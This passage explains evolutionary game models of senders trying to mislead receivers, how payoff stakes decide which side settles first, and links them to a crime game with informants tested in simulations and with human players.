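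In a finite population, one strategy on each side eventually takes over, and the side with less at stake is more likely to win. Suppose success is worth 2 more than failure to a sender and 4 more to a receiver. Receivers then switch strategies more readily and tend to settle first, on either belief or disbelief, and senders can exploit that choice. A penalty for failing to mislead would increase what senders have at stake. If it were large enough, senders would tend to settle first and receivers would be more likely to win.

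People may not copy one another as these simulated agents do, and none of these works tests its game on human players. The closest evidence comes from a related crime game that D'Orsogna and Perc (2014) describe in their review, *Statistical physics of crime*. The game includes informants, who commit crimes but also report other people's. In simulations and in laboratory sessions with human players, crime was higher when the rules excluded informants. This agreement supports using imitation models for crime, but players in that game don't give up any of their payoff to look for hidden offenders. Song and colleagues propose experiments that mix people with programmed agents to test whether committed investigators have the predicted effect.
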